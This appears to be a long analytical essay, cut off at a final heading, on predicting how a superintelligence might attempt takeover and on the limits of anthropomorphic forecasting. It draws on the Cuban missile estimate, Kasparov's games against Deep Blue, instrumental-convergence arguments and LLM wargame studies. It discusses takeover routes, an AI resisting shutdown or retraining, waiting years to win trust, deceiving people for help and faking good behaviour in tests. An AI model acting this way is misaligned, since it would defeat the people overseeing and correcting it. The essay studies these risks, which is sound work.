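# Predicting how a superintelligence would try to take over the world, and the limits of reasoning from human strategy

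## What it means to predict a superintelligence by imagining a human in its place

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and humanity's institutions, at almost every intellectual task, including planning. Many people who study the risks of AI fear that such a system might attempt a takeover, meaning that it would gain control over humanity's future that humans could not take back. No superintelligence exists yet, so anyone who wants to prepare for one, or to argue that preparing is wasted effort, has to predict how something nobody has observed would behave.

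People asked how a superintelligence would seize power tend to describe a coup, a war or a hacking campaign, with details borrowed from generals, dictators and criminals. They may have good reasons for choosing that story, but often they have only asked themselves what they would do if they were enormously intelligent and wanted to rule. That is anthropomorphic reasoning, which means predicting a non-human mind by asking what a human would want or do in its place.

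### Simulation and inference

Anthropomorphic reasoning is a kind of simulation. The forecaster imagines herself in another agent's position, with its information and problems, and attributes her own reaction to it. She needs no theory of how minds work because she uses her own mind as the model. She can change the inputs, for example by supposing that she is poor or expects an attack at dawn, but she cannot replace the way her mind turns those inputs into a decision.

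The alternative to simulation is inference, in which the forecaster lists what the other agent is trying to achieve, what it can do, what it knows and what stands in its way, then works out which actions would serve its aims within those limits. People reason this way about things they could never imagine being, such as an insurance company or a chess program. Inference is slow, and a wrong item on the list will spoil the result, but a critic can see the item and dispute it. In practice, most forecasters mix the two methods and fill gaps in an inference by simulation without noticing.

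Imagining oneself in another person's place is a good way to predict them because human brains are so alike. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an evolutionary explanation for why people do this. Other humans were the only serious intellectual rivals our ancestors met, and nobody can predict a rival by working through his neurons one at a time. It is far quicker to have one's own brain imitate his. The method is less reliable when the other mind is not human. Pulp magazine covers used to show bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators presumably had no theory of how an insect would come to desire a human; they put themselves in the alien's place and so gave it their own desires.

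The habit is an old one, which the philosopher David Hume called a "universal tendency". James Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, draws on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people do this more when they know much about humans and little about the thing they are trying to understand, when they badly want to explain or control what it does, and when they are lonely. Johnson writes about soldiers who work beside autonomous machines, but apart from loneliness, the theory fits superintelligence even better, since people know almost nothing about how one would behave and have strong reasons to want to know.

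### Mirror-imaging and the missiles in Cuba

Intelligence agencies have long seen simulation fail even between humans. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer (1999) warned CIA analysts against mirror-imaging, his term for filling gaps in their knowledge of another country by assuming it will act as the United States would. A sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is a sign of it. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the agencies' failure to foresee India's nuclear tests, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". In 1977, when evidence emerged of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it on the grounds that South Africa had "no enemy they could effectively use it on". Heuer conceded that analysts with no insight into the other side may have no other method,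 but said they should never place much confidence in the result.

The best-documented case is the US intelligence estimate on Cuba in 1962. Soviet arms shipments to the island sped up that summer, and on 19 September the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved an estimate of the buildup. Its drafters judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They considered whether the Soviets might install medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but concluded that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and that a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the missile sites. The CIA's own collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders of its type in the history of American intelligence.

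Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, did not accept that his staff had forgotten to think like Russians. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) called putting yourself in the other man's place the first rule of the trade, one his analysts did not need to be taught. They had looked at how cautiously the Soviets had behaved in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Castro, which they assumed the Soviets knew. They concluded that such a leadership would not take so large a risk, especially in Cuba. They went wrong, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

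Much of this is quite careful inference, but for one premise the analysts relied on simulating the Soviet decision-maker. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) re-examined Kent's defence and found that the decision-maker they imagined was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor", who understood American opinion as an American would. They had written in the estimate that the Soviets "evidently" recognised the danger of provoking an invasion, but nobody seems to have checked. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did fear an invasion, but by Smith's account he reckoned that once the missiles were ready to fire, the United States would not dare to act against them. The analysts missed this possibility. Researchers at the CIA (1964) thought Khrushchev's scheme "radically defective", but they also investigated why he had believed it rational, and found that until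 at least September he had expected the Americans to acquiesce.

Kent pointed out that his office had been right in hundreds of cases, despite its famous failure over Cuba. He argued that a statesman is normally sane, cannot decide alone, knows his country's traditions and interests, and is well informed, which leaves him so few choices that an analyst can often pick the right one. A superintelligence would certainly be well informed, but it might consult nobody, it would have no national tradition to respect, and "sane" has no settled meaning for a mind of unknown design. So the good record of this kind of forecasting among governments depends largely on conditions that would be missing with a superintelligence. One part of the Cuban failure may matter less, because a forecaster can more safely assume that a superintelligence will avoid gross blunders. But on Smith's reading, the analysts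 also overlooked an option, and a more capable planner would make that problem worse.

Simulating the adversary more thoroughly doesn't help much either. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff and recruited former Communists to sit on it. They soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent wrote that Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day" to them. The players had simulated a Communist in general, when the forecast required simulating the particular men in charge. Experts who role-play a superintelligence run the same risk, and unlike the former Communists, they have no experience of being what they imitate.

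One man, CIA director John McCone, correctly suspected that the Soviets would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He was on his honeymoon in France, worrying about the anti-aircraft missiles they had already sent there. The chronology *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, from JFK: The Last Speech, records that on 16 September he cabled his deputy to ask for a careful study of whether the Soviets could bring in nuclear missiles secretly if Cuban defences kept American planes away. In the cable, McCone reasoned from what the equipment would make possible and did not discuss Khrushchev's temperament. Smith cites a scholarly study that finds no general lesson in McCone's dissent, and one correct hunch is weak evidence for a method, but the cable is an example of reasoning from an opponent's abilities without guessing at his character.

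### Kasparov and the opposite mistake

People who distrust anthropomorphism can fall into mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and uncreative. One example is the story of an AI that continues with a task until it has wiped out humanity, never realising that nobody wanted this. If Anyone Builds It also warns of human extinction, but rejects this story because a system that predicts the world well enough would know what its operators meant, whether or not it cared.

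Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, made the mistake in public. In 1989 a French interviewer reminded him that computers had already beaten two top grandmasters and asked whether one would ever be champion. "Ridiculous!" he replied, in the translation published by Edward Winter in *Chess and Computers*. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He had some reason for confidence, since four years earlier he had played the leading manufacturers' best models and won 32–0, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. But instead of citing results, he told the interviewer that a machine would always remain a machine and that intelligence also meant intuition and imagination.

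On 10 February 1996, in the first game of Garry Kasparov's match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He might have played it himself, on the instinct that Black's scattered pawns and exposed king would make up for the loss. He had believed that no computer would, because a computer could not judge the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. Later he learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back, so for the program the move was not a sacrifice.

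Kasparov had ruled out the move because of how he thought machines played. Imagining a human in Deep Blue's place would have predicted it, but the human's reasons would have been unrelated to how Deep Blue chose. One correct prediction would therefore have been weak evidence that the method would predict the next move. Heuer noticed the same problem among intelligence analysts, who seldom learn whether an event they predicted happened for the reasons they expected.

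Kasparov won that match 4–2, helped by inferring that the program's priorities were to win material and attack the king. He steered for positions that offered it neither, and found that it played aimlessly in them. He thought he had "a few years left" before a computer could beat him.

The rematch came fifteen months later, in May 1997. IBM had improved the machine, which now examined 200 million positions a second according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Kasparov prepared the accepted anti-computer strategy of slow play and no early confrontation. It worked perfectly in the first game and never again, he complained in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*. His inference had been sound in 1996, but its premises were out of date. In the second game Deep Blue passed up a short-term gain in a way that struck him as showing "a very human sense of danger", and he eventually resigned. The final position was a draw,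 but neither player had seen it, Christopher Chabris wrote in *Brave New Chess World*, and a fan following on the internet was the first to point it out. Kasparov, who had once assumed that a computer could not plan, now assumed that it would not miss a tactic. He explained that he had trusted the machine's calculations.

Kasparov also hinted that a human had intervened, comparing the affair to the goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand in 1986. Almost all independent observers thought the suspicion was unfounded, as did the official appeals committee. When the moves did not fit his idea of a machine, Kasparov suspected the only other kind of mind he knew. If Anyone Builds It treats the two errors as one belief, that any working mind must work like a human one, and his case supports this rather well. He lost the match 3.5–2.5 but kept his title, which was not at stake.

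### Four questions in one forecast

A story about a takeover combines answers to several questions: whether the system would try to take over, whether it would succeed, what route it would take, and what people would notice beforehand. These questions need different evidence, so a method that helps answer one can be useless for another.

Whether the system would try depends on its aims, and simulation is most misleading on this question because it adds human motives without stating them. A forecaster who predicts that overworked AIs will want revenge has assumed resentment without arguing for it. Inference can do better if it starts from a sound premise about the system's aims. The main candidate is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. But nobody knows for certain what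 a future superintelligence will aim for, whereas Kasparov knew that Deep Blue was built to win at chess.

Success depends on an agent's ability relative to its opposition, and a forecaster can sometimes judge that without knowing what moves the agent will make. Bobby Fischer, the future champion, told a reader of his column in 1968 that a computer could eventually take the title, since it couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon. In 1989 Winter asked whether computers might become so good at analysing variations that their weakness at long-term planning would hardly matter. Neither man could have predicted the moves of the 1997 match. This pattern is called Vingean uncertainty, in which a forecaster is less sure of a more capable agent's next action but more sure of the result it will reach.

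The coup and the hacking campaign purport to describe the route to a takeover, which is the part of the prediction that deserves least trust. Heuer recommended an exercise called thinking backwards, in which analysts assume that an unexpected event has happened and then explain how it came about. They are often surprised to find that they can build a plausible account of something they had thought unlikely. The exercise is a good way to correct the belief that an event cannot happen, but it gives little reason to expect the event to happen in the way the analysts described. Similarly, a critic who shows that one imagined coup would fail has ruled out that route, but has shown little about the chance of a takeover by another.

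Which warning signs to look for depends partly on the route. After the Cuban crisis, the CIA's inspector general searched the files and found eight reports that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these, out of more than a thousand items, should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but none had arrived before his office finished the estimate. A forecaster with no confidence in any particular route can still ask, as McCone did, what the other side could do unseen.

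## Checking a forecast for assumptions that hold only of humans

Takeover forecasts are usually stories, and a story doesn't show which details the forecaster inferred and which she supplied by imagining herself as the AI. She can sort them by breaking the story into individual claims and asking what supports each one.

Most of the claims concern the system's aims, the means it would use, the constraints on it, its timing, or its organisation (who would do the work and who would take orders from whom). A single sentence often combines several. For example, "Fearing for its life, it will strike at once" contains one claim about aims and another about timing, and a reader who finds the fear plausible tends to accept the claim about timing without noticing it.

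Claims that use emotional verbs need to be rewritten as claims about behavior before anyone can check them. "It fears shutdown" can be rewritten as "it will act to prevent shutdown", which could be true of a system that feels nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even experts describe AI systems as if they had intentions, and so assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute.

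The forecaster then asks three questions about each claim:

- Would a competent agent do this in pursuit of almost any goal? If so, the claim can stay.
- Does it hold of humans because of their bodies, their evolution or their societies? If it has no other support, she strikes it out.
- Does it follow from how developers trained this particular system? If so, it is only as good as the evidence about that training.

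If none of the questions about a claim gets a yes, the claim is a guess. Striking out a claim means that the original reason for believing it no longer holds. The claim may still be true, and quite often a different reason supports part of it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the grounds for prediction in a similar way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If designers succeed in giving an AI the goal they chose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If someone makes a digital copy of a human brain, the copy may inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And some reasons for action apply to agents with very different goals. The brain copy is an exception because claims about human psychology might well be true of it.

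Bostrom illustrated how little of human nature one can assume in other AIs. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, and Benny Hill, the comedian, seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical in structure. Even an alien would probably have more in common with them than an AI would. Because the alien would have evolved, we shouldn't be surprised if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of these for their own sake.

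### What almost any goal requires

Claims that hold for almost any goal come mainly from the theory of instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only purpose is to play chess.

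A chess-playing robot takes whatever actions it expects to serve its chess best. Being switched off would end its games, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will act to prevent shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to live. More computing power and energy would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process. It also has a reason to protect the goal itself. Omohundro imagined an agent that loved books until an arsonist changed its goal to burning them, after which it would work against what it had originally wanted.

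The argument assumes that the robot chooses consistently. Omohundro thought that advanced systems would learn to do this because inconsistent choices waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can take money from him at each stage. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, but a system able to redesign itself would look for all its weaknesses in advance. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping some of them, and correcting them takes effort.

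Bostrom based his own version on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He then argued that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably adopt them. He discussed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize that it has reason to pursue these aims, so this kind of prediction should become more useful as AI improves. He also thought the word "drive" was misleading, because most adults have good reason to file a tax return whatever their other goals, yet they don't have a drive to do it.

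People accumulate wealth largely for status, but Bostrom argued that an AI with no society to impress could still want more resources than it needed to run, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them and the checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

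### What convergence leaves open

Bostrom's proviso about what it takes to acquire resources is easy to forget. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that people tend to confuse: that resources would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is not at all likely to try, because the money isn't worth the time it would take to get. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources.

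Gallow then tests the thesis in a mathematical model. An ideally rational agent is choosing among several acts. It assigns every possible world *W* a score *D(W)* for how well that world satisfies its desires, and it values an act *A* at

Σ *D(W)* × *P*<sub>A</sub>*(W)*,

where *P*<sub>A</sub>*(W)* is the probability of that world if it performs *A*. Nobody knows the agent's desires, so Gallow draws the scores at random, favouring no world over another and making each score independent of the rest. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then just as likely to prefer one as the other. Acquiring resources has no advantage over leaving them alone.

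An agent with three or more acts to choose from is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of values that an act might have for the agent is proportional to √Σ*P*<sub>A</sub>*(W)*². This quantity is 1 for an act that is certain to produce one particular world, and ½ for an act that could equally well produce any of four. The certain act is therefore more likely to have a very high or very low value for the agent, and the best of several acts tends to be one with a wide spread. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

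Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires unchanged, as Bostrom predicted. In decisions with several stages, he finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or resources as such. A new and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by surviving than by ending its own existence.

These results count heavily against "almost any goal" taken literally. They are weaker evidence about the goals an AI is likely to have, because independent random scores produce desires with no pattern, so two worlds that differ by one grain of sand can be as far apart in value as any other two. Developers want systems that can run businesses or cure diseases, and time and money help with both. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it, but sets the point aside. The claim that an AI would seek resources is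 therefore safest when limited to goals that extend over time and that resources would help to achieve. Whether a given system has such a goal depends on its training.

Whether the system would have goals at all is also an open question. The researcher Katja Grace starts with it when she outlines the usual argument for danger in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), before listing the holes she sees in that argument. People who expect the system to have goals usually argue that goal-directed behaviour is worth money and that training may produce it unintentionally.

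Suppose that an AI does have a lasting goal and does want resources. It might still do better by trading with people than by fighting them. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made the likelihood of aggression depend on what the AI expects from conflict compared with what it expects from cooperation. In symbols, conflict pays if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*,

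where *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *W* and *L* are the values to it of winning and losing, and *C* is the value of cooperating. With invented figures of 100 for winning, 0 for losing and 60 for cooperating, the AI needs a better than 60 per cent chance before it attacks. If cooperation is worth only 5, anything over 5 per cent will do. Instrumental convergence supplies none of these numbers. An AI that might win but could not be confident of it has less to gain from a fight, and Shulman concluded that the drives are less threatening in such cases than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests.

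Peace on these terms would not be very secure. Bostrom described an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with humanity because that yields more digits. It would turn on people as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

### Power, revenge and the fear of death

Stories about takeover tend to give the AI a love of power. Humans have social reasons to love power, since wealth and influence bring status, friends and mates, but those reasons don't apply to an AI. An AI with a lasting goal would still have a reason to seek power as a means to that goal. A ruler who enjoys ruling wants everyone to know who is in charge, while an AI that needed control only as a means might prefer that nobody noticed. It would also stop seeking power when getting more would set back its goal more than help it.

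If Anyone Builds It rejects the story in which an overworked AI takes revenge, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness or a sense of fairness in humans. But Omohundro, crediting Shulman, described one situation in which an AI might deliberately make itself vengeful. If it came to value retaliation even when retaliating left it worse off, and let its rivals see this, the threat could deter them from harming it. This argument doesn't support the usual story, in which the AI hides its resentment, because a grudge can deter rivals only if they know about it beforehand.

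The assumption that an AI would fear death appears even in academic journals. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that anthropomorphic and speculative depictions of AI prevailed. In one of the papers, AI develops motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown without any such awareness, so a forecaster who drops the assumption that an AI fears death can still predict that it will try to stay running.

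Software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so Bostrom thought that such an agent might care little about preserving one particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carried on. The AI might accept deletion if a copy was running elsewhere, but strongly resist retraining that left it running with different goals. Most humans would probably rather have their goals changed than die, even if a copy of them lived on.

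A story in which people can stop the AI by bombing one headquarters or pulling one plug assumes that the AI, like a human, has a single body. An AI could run copies of itself in many places, though every copy would still need hardware that takes up space and draws power. Forecasters also tend to give the AI a band of loyal followers. A dictator needs followers because he sleeps, can be in only one place and cannot do an army's work himself. An AI might staff its organisation with copies instead, but the copies might not always agree, because a goal such as "keep me running" refers to a different "me" in each of them. Until machines can do all the necessary physical work, the AI would also need some human help, which it could get by hiring or deceiving people who felt no loyalty to it.

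### Waiting for decades

Human conspirators hurry because they grow old, lose office and fall out with one another. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an AI with no natural lifespan would not face this pressure. It could spend years or decades gathering resources and winning trust, while people came to depend on it for infrastructure, security and even essential decisions. By the time it acted openly, people would be less able to resist.

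Yampolskiy is right that competence does not require haste, but part of his argument relies on a human assumption. He notes that evolutionary biology and behavioural economics often treat patience as a mark of intelligence, but those fields study living creatures, whose patience evolved. An AI's patience would depend on its goal. If it valued a result this year far above the same result in ten years, it would hurry no matter how long it could survive.

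Ageing is also only one reason to act soon. While an AI waits, its developers may discover its aims, retrain it or replace it, and a rival AI may get ahead. Waiting makes sense as long as the AI's position improves faster than these dangers grow. If people relied on it more every year, it might wait a very long time, but if its replacement was already in training, it might have only months. A forecaster who removes "within weeks" from a prediction therefore has no grounds to replace it with "after decades". She can still say that the AI *could* wait, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that its aims are harmless.

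### Is takeover itself a human projection?

Some critics argue that predicting a takeover at all assumes a human motive. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as often violent primates. Intelligence, they wrote, no more generates that drive than horns do. They suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, since female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males frequently fight over mates. They also argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker also attributes the drive to dominate to evolution, not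 intelligence.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, written by a psychologist, adds that aggression is a sophisticated adaptation that takes evolution thousands or millions of years to produce and does not appear by accident. It attributes the fear of AI to an ancient wariness of strangers, which also leads people to assume that ghosts and aliens mean them harm. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* (2020) also traces the story of the robot rebellion to human psychology, but concedes that this does not settle whether such a rebellion could happen. That concession is important because people can be in danger from something even if they fear it for bad reasons.

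The evolutionary objection defeats any forecast in which the AI wants to rule because it is clever. It has much less force against instrumental convergence, since the chess robot has no instincts. Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They infer that robots will remain under our command, whereas Bostrom infers that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still have reason to get people out of its way. To answer him, they would need to show that the goals people set will not give a machine such reasons, or that people can reliably give a machine the goals they intend. The behaviour of elephants doesn't help to show either, because nobody chose an elephant's goals.

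The psychologist in Quillette argues that we will shape AI to serve us, as we bred dogs to serve us, and that it will have whatever emotions we wish to give it. But dog breeders could rely on behavior when choosing which animals to breed, because no dog understood the test well enough to fake a good temper. A superintelligence might understand its tests well enough to fake good behavior, so dogs are rather poor evidence that training will make AI turn out as its makers wish.

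Preston Estep (2025) lists eight ways in which digital AI differs from people and concludes that most of them could defuse conflict. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) concludes nearly the opposite, that the more an AI differs from humans, the harder it is to predict and control, and the greater the risk. Both are doubtful as general rules, because the same difference can raise or lower the risk. An AI that does not age is under less pressure to strike, but it can wait until resistance is hopeless. One that can copy itself has less to lose when someone shuts down one machine, but it is also harder to stop. An AI that needs no followers does not have to seize plunder to reward them, but it also cannot be restrained by soldiers refusing to fire.

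Counting the differences does not help much either, since one difference that led to conflict could outweigh seven that did not. Estep's conclusion is reasonable and a good corrective for forecasters who picture AI as a rival tribe, but the word "could" leaves open how likely peace would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this criticism but still expect disaster. They reject the argument from revenge and instead predict an AI that is indifferent to humanity and is likely to kill people as a side effect of its plans or as a step towards something else. Omohundro and Bostrom had made this argument from indifference years before the 2025 book, so it was not invented to rescue the conclusion.

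The argument assumes that the AI has lasting goals, that those goals leave out human welfare, and that it does better by harming people than by leaving them alone or trading with them. Instrumental convergence gives some support to the third assumption. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the second as a complex consequence of training. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build an AI that cared only about the digits of pi than one that shared human values, though a system trained on human writing may be different. Indifference is a better premise than revenge because it does not require the AI to have a particular human emotion. But it is still a claim about training, and the forecaster should not assume it is true of almost any AI.

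### One forecast, claim by claim

Here is an invented forecast of the usual sort:

> Once the AI sees how much cleverer it is than its makers, it will want to rule them. It will begin by acquiring money and computing power. It will strike within weeks, before anyone can switch it off. A circle of loyal human supporters will take over key posts on its behalf. It will direct them from a single data centre, which it will defend to the last because it is afraid to die. After it wins, it will punish the engineers who confined it.

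The six sentences contain eight claims.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will want to rule because it is cleverer | Aim | Struck out: intelligence does not supply the motive | It may seek control as a means, if it has a lasting goal and expects conflict to pay better than cooperation |
| It will acquire money and computing power | Means | Survives as a tendency | It will do so where they help with its goal and cost less than they are worth to it |
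| It will strike within weeks | Timing | Struck out: human impatience | It could hurry or wait, depending on its goal and on whether delay helps it |
| It will try to prevent shutdown | Constraint | Survives for most lasting goals | It may accept the loss of one copy if others carry on |
| Loyal supporters will take key posts | Organisation | Struck out: a human ruler's problem | It needs human help with whatever machines cannot yet do, but not loyalty |
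| It will operate from one data centre | Organisation | Struck out: a human body | It needs hardware and power somewhere |
| It will defend the site because it fears death | Aim | Struck out: human biology | It has reason to protect its goal, and the site only so far as the goal depends on it |
| It will punish the engineers | Aim | Struck out: human resentment | It might retaliate if it had threatened to do so beforehand as a deterrent |

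Training could make some of the struck claims true of an AI. A system trained to behave as people do might take revenge or plead for its life, whether or not it felt anything, and evidence of such behaviour in that system would be a good reason to restore the corresponding claim. Without such evidence, the forecaster can make only general claims like these. If the AI has a lasting goal that leaves out human welfare, it will probably gather resources where they are easy to get and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goal. It will need hardware and, for some time, human help. It will move against people if it expects to gain more from conflict than from cooperation, and it may do so early or late.

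## Whether AI systems trained on human writing plan as humans do

Omohundro and Bostrom worked out their arguments before anyone had trained a capable AI on human writing. Today's leading systems are large language models, which first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it by people. Developers then train them to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Such an AI has no human body or ancestry, but it has learned a great deal of what humans have thought, which might make its plans easier for a human to guess.

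### The case for asking what a person would do

If Anyone Builds It advises forecasters to look closely at how developers make an AI. Language models are trained on human writing. To predict the next line of a general's memoirs or a swindler's letter, a model has to learn what generals and swindlers tend to do next, and its predictions improve as it captures more of human reasoning, including the errors. A forecaster who imagines herself in the AI's place therefore has more justification than the illustrators who drew insects as attracted to women. The AI learned from people like her, so some of her guesses about it may be right.

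When a language model faces a new problem, the plans it can most easily produce are those in its training text, almost all of which people carried out, proposed or made up. An AI that set out to seize power would already know dozens of stories about machines doing so, along with essays predicting how it might happen. A human forecast could even come true because the AI had read it.

Training on many people's writing does not make an AI system resemble any particular person. A language model can continue a speech by a pacifist or a tyrant, but a forecaster can infer little from that about which of them it will act like when it has its own task. Knowing a takeover plot from a story also gives an AI no reason to use it. The people guarding against a takeover have read the same stories, so a competent planner would expect them to be prepared.

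### What later training and copying change

After training on human text, a system goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. When a program does the scoring, nobody has to approve of the method or understand it, so training strengthens any approach that passes the test, including one that no human would think of. Game-playing programs have found strategies this way that nobody taught them. Language models start from human habits, so at first reinforcement probably selects among things that people already do. There is less reason to expect the result to look human as this training continues.

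Developers can also run thousands of copies of one trained model at once. No human organisation has ever had thousands of members with identical educations and habits who all start work together and write faster than anyone can read. A forecaster therefore has no experience to draw on when trying to imagine being one of the copies.

There are good reasons both for and against expecting these systems to plan as humans do. Which reasons matter more is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on how the systems behave.

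### Wargames with people and without them

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three now outdated OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). All played the same fictional crisis, in which an American carrier group meets a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players advised a President whose first priority was to protect American servicemen and women, followed by limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan a response. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total.

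The experts and the models played separate games. In each simulated game, a single model wrote out a discussion among six imagined players and then gave their decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

On the other actions, the models were more warlike than the experts in some ways but not in others. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon handle targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included the President's priorities, although one of these was to avoid escalation.

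The models' simulated discussions were less convincing than their decisions. Lamparth and colleagues complained of a "farcical harmony" among the imagined players, and describing those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The models seem to have simulated a generic security expert, much as Kent's former Communists had simulated a generic Communist.

Lamparth and colleagues told the models to imitate people, so they were testing how well a model predicts experts. A system could do this badly and still plan as humans do, or do it very well and plan quite differently when nobody has asked it to imitate anyone.

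*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to testing how models plan for themselves. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

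The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it familiar to any student of strategy. They weighed credibility and reputation, bluffed, and expressed concern about looking weak. Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but in most of its more serious moves it went further than it had announced. Payne thinks the models' strategic abilities probably come from training on human discourse, including books on strategy. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of exceeding its announcements to poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2, which valued restraint and consistency, was projecting its own way of reasoning onto its opponent, a mistake Heuer warned the CIA about.

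The models' choices were stranger than their stated reasoning. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing badly. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. A forecaster who read the reasoning and assumed that the models shared the human dread of any nuclear use would have been badly wrong.

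Payne had no human players, so it is harder to say how far the models' play departs from what humans would do. He compares the games with history, in which no great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use. But real leaders know that people will die, whereas a player mostly stands to lose the game, so people might also use the weapons freely if they were playing to win. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writers who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If so, the models planned as humans do on paper, which is different from how presidents behave in office. A system that learns from text may miss the fear that kept people from acting on what they wrote.

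Payne also describes the models in the 2024 wargame as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but those mixed results don't support so strong a conclusion.

GPT-5.2's games show the risk of predicting a model's behaviour from its apparent character. It was cautious and never beat another model in games without a deadline, but it escalated sharply in games with one and won 75 per cent of them. Its opponents had predicted that its earlier restraint would continue. Payne suspects that training on human raters' preferences had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling it out, though he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change. People change under pressure too, but forecasters know more about how pressure affects people than about how it affects models.

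### Familiar arguments at inhuman speed

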